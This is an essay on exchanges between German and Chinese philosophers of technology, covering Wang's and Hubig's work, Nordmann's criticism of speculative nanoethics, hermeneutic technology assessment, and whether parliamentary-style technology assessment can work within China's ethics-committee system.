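Fudan University lists two later papers on other aspects of AI. In 2024 Wang and two co-authors published a model for identifying and governing the risks of large AI models from the perspective of ESG, the environmental, social and governance criteria that investors use to judge companies. Energy use would fit easily under the environmental criteria and bias under the social ones. But ESG criteria usually apply to organisations, whereas the 2022 article sorted risks by the parts of a model. In a 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues consider the possibilities and challenges of "moral growth" in language models. This subject is further from TA, which deals with a technology's consequences for people and their surroundings, not with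 whether the technology can develop morally.

### The objection to speculative ethics

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, with whom Wang later edited a volume on AI ethics, had helped edit the book in which the term "nanoethics" first appeared. In 2007 he published a sharp criticism of the new field. He objected to "if, then" reasoning that introduces a mere possibility and then treats it as something on its way. For example, an ethicist might write that if engineers could one day link brains to computers, then society must decide now who may have the link. Nordmann thought that this wastes scarce moral attention on remote futures and neglects nearer problems.

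Wang and her co-authors do not discuss his criticism, though parts of their article are open to it. They write that in the near future nanocomputers may be embedded in the body, perhaps until human and machine become one. They also argue that, because nanotechnology still belongs to the future, every possibility might become real. This does not follow, since an unfinished technology may have limits that people do not yet know.

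The objection does not apply to other parts of the article. Fourteen toxicologists had set out a fifteen-year research programme on the safety of nanomaterials in 2006, and workers were already handling the particles, so asking what those workers should know about the risks is not speculation. Nor does the objection apply to the 2022 article on AI, whose examples of the apple and the photographs come from actual tests. But an ethicist who focuses only on measurable risks and benefits may never ask what a technology is for. Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, identified a widespread habit of framing the issues as risks and benefits, and called for new kinds of analysis.

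Grunwald has proposed hermeneutic, or interpretive, TA, in which the assessor treats a vision of the future as evidence of present hopes, fears and assumptions, without having to believe it. The history in Wang's article shows why this could be useful. In 1986 the American futurist Eric Drexler described self-replicating machines that might threaten life on Earth, and in 2000 the computer engineer Bill Joy repeated the warning. The story drew the attention of environmental groups and was followed by calls for a moratorium, so an assessor can see that it mattered without settling whether anyone could build such machines. This partly answers Nordmann, because the assessor is studying a dispute that is really taking place. But hermeneutic TA leaves the physical risks to toxicologists, and it may come too late if nobody has yet imagined the harm, as with CFCs in 1930.

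Hubig took up the proposal in the 2018 yearbook of philosophy of technology, which he co-edited with Nordmann and others. According to his list of publications, he wrote a commentary on Grunwald's essay about the hermeneutic side of TA and then answered a second text by Grunwald under the title "Where are the philosophers when TA needs them?" The titles show that they debated the role of philosophy in TA, but not how far they disagreed.

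Grunwald's proposal depends on the premise that people build their visions from present knowledge and norms. Wang's 2011 article contains this premise, but she and her co-authors treat it mainly as a difficulty for anyone who wants to justify a judgement about the future. They come closer to Grunwald only at the end, where they recall Drexler's three questions, about what is possible, what is achievable and what we want, and ask who should decide which possibilities become real. People can discuss what they want from publicly funded research without assuming that any particular vision will come true. But to decide which dangers to investigate first, they would still need a way to tell plausible dangers from remote ones, which the article does not provide.

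## What passed between German and Chinese philosophers of technology

Chinese philosophers were following German thought on technology long before Wang wrote about it. Liu Baojie (2026), in *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, cites a 1978 Chinese report on an East German conference about the philosophy of the technical sciences, and a 1980 translation of an essay by Hans Jonas. In 1997, the journal that printed the Jonas essay, 国外社会科学 ("Social Sciences Abroad"), published Bai Xi's translation of an article by Grunwald on the theoretical possibility and practical significance of an ethics of technology. Wang completed her master's degree in Berlin that year, and Grunwald had not yet moved to Karlsruhe.

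In 1983 Chen Changshu, whom Liu Baojie regards as the founder of philosophy of technology in China, set out eight groups of problems for the field, one of which included the principles for evaluating and forecasting technology. Chen wanted philosophers to work on these problems under the guidance of Marxism and with China's circumstances in view. German authors were therefore adding methods and arguments to a subject that Chinese philosophers had already proposed to study.

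### The philosophers around Dalian

Most of the documented exchange went through Dalian University of Technology, where Wang worked from 2002. Liu Zeyuan, a senior philosopher there, belonged to what he called the "Northeastern school", a group at three technical universities that mainly studied technological innovation. Northeastern University, another of the three, published a long series of doctoral theses, and Liu Baojie says that half of them introduced foreign thought. These covered the American philosophers John Dewey and Don Ihde, Soviet philosophy and American engineering ethics. No title in the series mentions Germany, so the Dalian philosophers seem to have covered a subject that Northeastern's theses did not.

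Two scholars based in Germany helped them. Li Wenchao, who directed the Potsdam edition of Leibniz's works, founded a research institute for German philosophy of technology at Dalian. This institute may be the Center for German Philosophy of Technology that Wang later directed. Hans Poser, a philosopher at the Technical University of Berlin, became honorary director of Dalian's institute of philosophy. Poser had worked with Hubig in Berlin in the late 1980s on a study of how engineers design with computers, which may explain how Hubig joined the exchange.

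Hubig spoke at a German-Chinese symposium in Berlin in 2003, and Chinese editors published several of his articles in 2005. According to Hubig's own list, the journal *World Philosophy* printed translations of two articles from 2001, one on provisional morality and one on how institutions act in the economy. *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* printed his article on the methods of technology assessment and conflicts of value. Chinese readers could therefore read his main ideas two years before he set out the full theory in his German book.

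In the same year, Li and Liu Zeyuan edited a Chinese volume on German philosophy of technology. It reprinted two of Hubig's articles and included a debate in which Li and Liu joined Poser and Hubig to discuss the history of the field in the German-speaking countries.

Hubig spoke and wrote about sustainability and values over several years. In Berlin in 2003 he gave a talk on planning when values conflict, and its title described sustainability as the preservation of option values. When he lectured on the subject in Dalian in July 2005, the title also mentioned legacy values. In 2009 the Sino-German Center for Research Promotion, which the two countries' research funders run jointly in Beijing, published a version in which Hubig asked whether sustainability means preserving legacy values or option values. The changing titles suggest that he was developing the theory as he presented it, though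 nothing shows that Chinese listeners prompted the changes.

The center's 2012 volume contains a text by Hubig on regulating the genetic engineering of plants, with the same English title as a chapter he published in 2008. Some of the exchange therefore presented existing work to new readers.

### Wang's part

The table compares events in Hubig's list with what Fudan University reports about Wang's career.

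| Date | Event | Wang's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Hubig speaks at the Berlin symposium | In Magdeburg on a research grant from August to October; no known role in the symposium |
| July 2005 | Hubig lectures in Dalian | Associate professor there; no known role in the visit |
| 2005 | Chinese editors publish Hubig's articles | Possibly translator or co-author of one |
| 2007 | *Philosophical Research* publishes an article by Wang and Hubig | Co-author |
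| 2009 and 2012 | The Sino-German Center publishes its volumes | No known role |
| September 2010 | Hubig gives four lectures in Dalian | Professor there; possibly the host |
| September 2011 | Hubig is guest professor at Dalian and Fudan | Professor at Dalian, not yet back at Fudan |
| Autumn 2017 | Hubig gives five lectures at Fudan | Professor there; possibly the host |

The 2007 article is the strongest evidence because Wang's name is on it. Her part in the 2005 translations is harder to establish because Hubig does not name the translators. She may have translated the article on assessment methods, which would explain why her 2022 article on AI credits it to both her and Hubig while Hubig's list does not, but this is a guess.

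It is also unclear whether Hubig's lectures influenced Wang. She began a three-year stay in Stuttgart in August 2005, a month after Hubig visited Dalian, so his visit may have helped to arrange it. Two of his 2010 lectures in Dalian dealt with the challenge that nanotechnology poses to technology ethics, and Wang published her review of nanoethics with two Dalian colleagues the following year. She may well have heard the lectures. But she and her colleagues rely on another German author, Grunwald, for their central argument about uncertainty, so the timing is weak evidence of Hubig's influence.

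Wang did not return to Fudan until 2016, so she held no post there when Hubig visited in 2011 and spoke on the history of dialectics from Zeno to Hegel and the Marxists. In 2017 his topics at Fudan included uncertainty in bioethics and Jonas's ethics of the future. Wang was by then directing the university's Center for Biomedical Ethics, so it is more plausible that she invited him in 2017 than in 2011.

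Li, Liu Zeyuan and Poser deserve much of the credit for the institutions and publications through which Hubig first reached Chinese readers. Wang's distinctive contribution was to study in Stuttgart for several years, write with Hubig, and then spend years on a research project and a book about German technology ethics.

### What reached German readers

Far less passed from Chinese to German philosophers, at least judging by Hubig's list of publications and lectures. It contains about ten entries for texts in Chinese but only one title about Chinese technology ethics. Liu Baojie sees a similar imbalance from the Chinese side. He describes 2001 to 2015 as a period of translating and reviewing foreign work, and thinks Chinese philosophers of technology still have too little influence abroad.

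The exchange clarified where the two sides misunderstood each other. *The Ethics of Today's Science and Technology* (Li and Poser 2008) collects papers in English by German and Chinese authors. Its editors report that both sides agreed on which problems they shared, but saw, expressed and thought about them differently. Their example is the word "science", which in English usually means the natural sciences, whereas the German *Wissenschaft* includes the humanities. They say that the Western tradition understands science as a disinterested search for truth, and above all for general laws, while the Chinese understanding seems to involve "an immediate connection of science and its practical use".

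The difference matters for early assessment. Someone who thinks of science as a search for truth may want ethics to begin when an engineer applies the results, while connecting science directly with its use gives more reason to ask ethical questions about the research itself. The Chinese policy term for ethics governance reflects this connection by including 科技 (*keji*), which combines the words for science and technology.

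The history of the field in China partly supports Li and Poser. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen wrote in 1957 that combining theory with practice mattered most in the technical sciences. But Qian also distinguished the technical sciences from the natural sciences and from engineering, and the relation between science and technology was the first of Chen's eight groups of problems. Chinese philosophers could therefore separate science and technology, which makes Li and Poser's contrast more useful as a warning to translators than as a description of how Chinese scholars think.

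In October 2006 Hubig gave a talk at ITAS in Karlsruhe titled "Chinesische Technikethik auf dem Weg (zurück?) zur Klugheitsethik?" ("Chinese ethics of technology on the way (back?) to an ethics of prudence?"). An ethics of prudence relies on practical judgement about what is wise in a particular situation, rather than deriving the answer from a principle. The word "back" presumably alludes to older Chinese moral traditions. Hubig later presented his own provisional morality under the heading of prudence in Grunwald's handbook, so he was asking whether Chinese ethicists were approaching a position like his. This comparison could reveal a real similarity, but it also risks treating Chinese thought as interesting mainly where it resembles German thought.

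Wang was in Stuttgart at the time and could have been one of his sources. There is no evidence that she was at the Karlsruhe talk, the only dated event in the exchange that took place at ITAS. Her documented ties are overwhelmingly with Stuttgart.

Her later connections give her a more active role in Germany. Fudan University lists her on the academic advisory board of the *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie*, the yearbook that Hubig and Nordmann have edited with others since 2015. She can use the position to influence what German philosophers discuss, though membership alone does not show how she has used it. With Nordmann and Carl Mitcham she has also edited *AI Ethics – A Cross-Cultural Dialogue*, which Fudan described in June 2026 as in press with Springer. Chinese editors collected German work for Chinese readers in 2005, but for this book a Chinese, an American and a German philosopher are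 choosing the contributions together, for readers of English.

### Can technology assessment work in China?

Institutions for technology assessment are harder to transfer between Germany and China than philosophers' articles. Germany has an office that advises parliament, whereas China has a system built around ethics committees and state guidance.

In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on strengthening the ethics governance of science and technology. They require ethics to come first, from the start of research, and make universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for managing ethical questions in their own work. An organisation must set up an ethics committee if its research in fields such as medicine, the life sciences or artificial intelligence involves sensitive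 matters. The opinions also call for early warning of ethical risks and encourage "reasonable" public participation.

Technology assessment also serves as early warning, but it examines a technology and its alternatives, whereas an ethics committee usually examines a research project. With the crop for salty soil, a committee at the breeding institute can ask whether a field trial is safe and whether the farmers have agreed to it. Hubig's "return to the root" begins with questions the committee would not normally ask, such as whether better soil management could feed the region just as well, or who would gain if seed producers controlled the supply.

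A committee can stop a project or demand changes, while TAB can only inform people who may ignore it. Wang seems to take a favourable view of the Chinese committees, judging by the title of her two-page article in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, "Ethics committees promote responsible research in China". According to Fudan University, she sits on the medical ethics subcommittee of the National Ethics Committee and on Shanghai's expert committee on AI ethics and governance. These roles make her well placed to explain how committees work, but they also give her a stake in their reputation.

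Germany uses both ethics committees and parliamentary technology assessment. In 2022 Hubig helped write a guide for university ethics committees that review research projects on artificial intelligence. German researchers may therefore have to satisfy a committee while TAB advises parliament on the same technology. It is harder to say whether a country can do without advice like TAB's, or get it in some other way.

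The argument that technology assessment needs democratic institutions is that they let people use unwelcome findings to challenge the government. In the Bundestag, an opposition party can quote a published assessment against the government, and affected people can use it in court, in the press or at the next election. If the government alone commissions and receives a study, the assessor has reason to leave out an option that the government has already rejected. The study may then mislead its readers even if it is accurate about every option it includes. Public participation has a similar weakness if officials decide which objections count as reasonable.

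The opposing case is that assessors can do most of their work without a parliament. Companies can follow the VDI guideline, and researchers can use constructive assessment in a laboratory. Any government has reason to learn early that a new refrigerant will damage the atmosphere, and a ministry or an academy of sciences can commission the work and compare the options. Democracy does not guarantee such advice either, since the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

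In *Towards a Global Technology Assessment*, Hahn (2019) examined these possibilities in Germany, China and India. She wrote it as a doctoral thesis while working at ITAS, and Grunwald was one of its two examiners. Hahn analysed policy documents from all three countries and interviewed people from research, technology assessment and policy in China and India. She asked how each country debates technology and makes decisions about it. She looked for activities that resemble TA, even if nobody calls them that, and for the "habitats" in which they can function.

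Hahn proposes ethics and public engagement as possible common ground. She argues for adding a global level to TA because technologies and problems such as climate change cross borders, while most assessors still work for a national audience. But she gives each country its own model and recommendations rather than simply recommending the German arrangement to all of them, and she considers how different values may limit a global approach.

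Her method works well for finding out what officials and scholars understand by TA, but less well for finding out whether people affected by a technology can change a decision, because her interviewees came from professional circles. She particularly thanks Miao Liao and Yandong Zhao for helping her reach interviewees in China. This suggests that researchers in Karlsruhe had Chinese contacts separate from Wang's connection with Stuttgart.

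Of Hahn's two elements, ethics is more clearly established in China's institutions. The 2022 opinions specify who must set up an ethics committee but are much less specific about how the public should take part. Grunwald's definition of TA requires inclusion, so even a well-run system of committees would not meet it unless it gave the people affected a real part in the assessment.

Chinese scholars have their own reasons for wanting more than ethical principles and project reviews. In *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, Wang Shuo of Tsinghua University argues that traditional normative research gives little effective guidance to those who govern technology, and recommends surveys, case studies, data analysis and experimental simulations. Assessors in Karlsruhe would recognise many of these methods. Wang Shuo also wants Chinese ethicists to balance borrowing from international debates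 with building their own body of knowledge. This gives them a reason to adapt foreign methods instead of adopting a foreign institution whole.

The functional case is therefore persuasive for the methods, since committees could start by comparing a proposed technology with its alternatives, or by asking who bears the long-term risks, without a parliament. The democratic case is stronger for the role of an adviser who widens the options in a public decision. Such an adviser must be able to publish a finding that a technology the state favours is unnecessary, and still keep the post and the funding. Something other than an elected parliament could conceivably provide that protection, but nobody in this exchange has described an alternative in detail.
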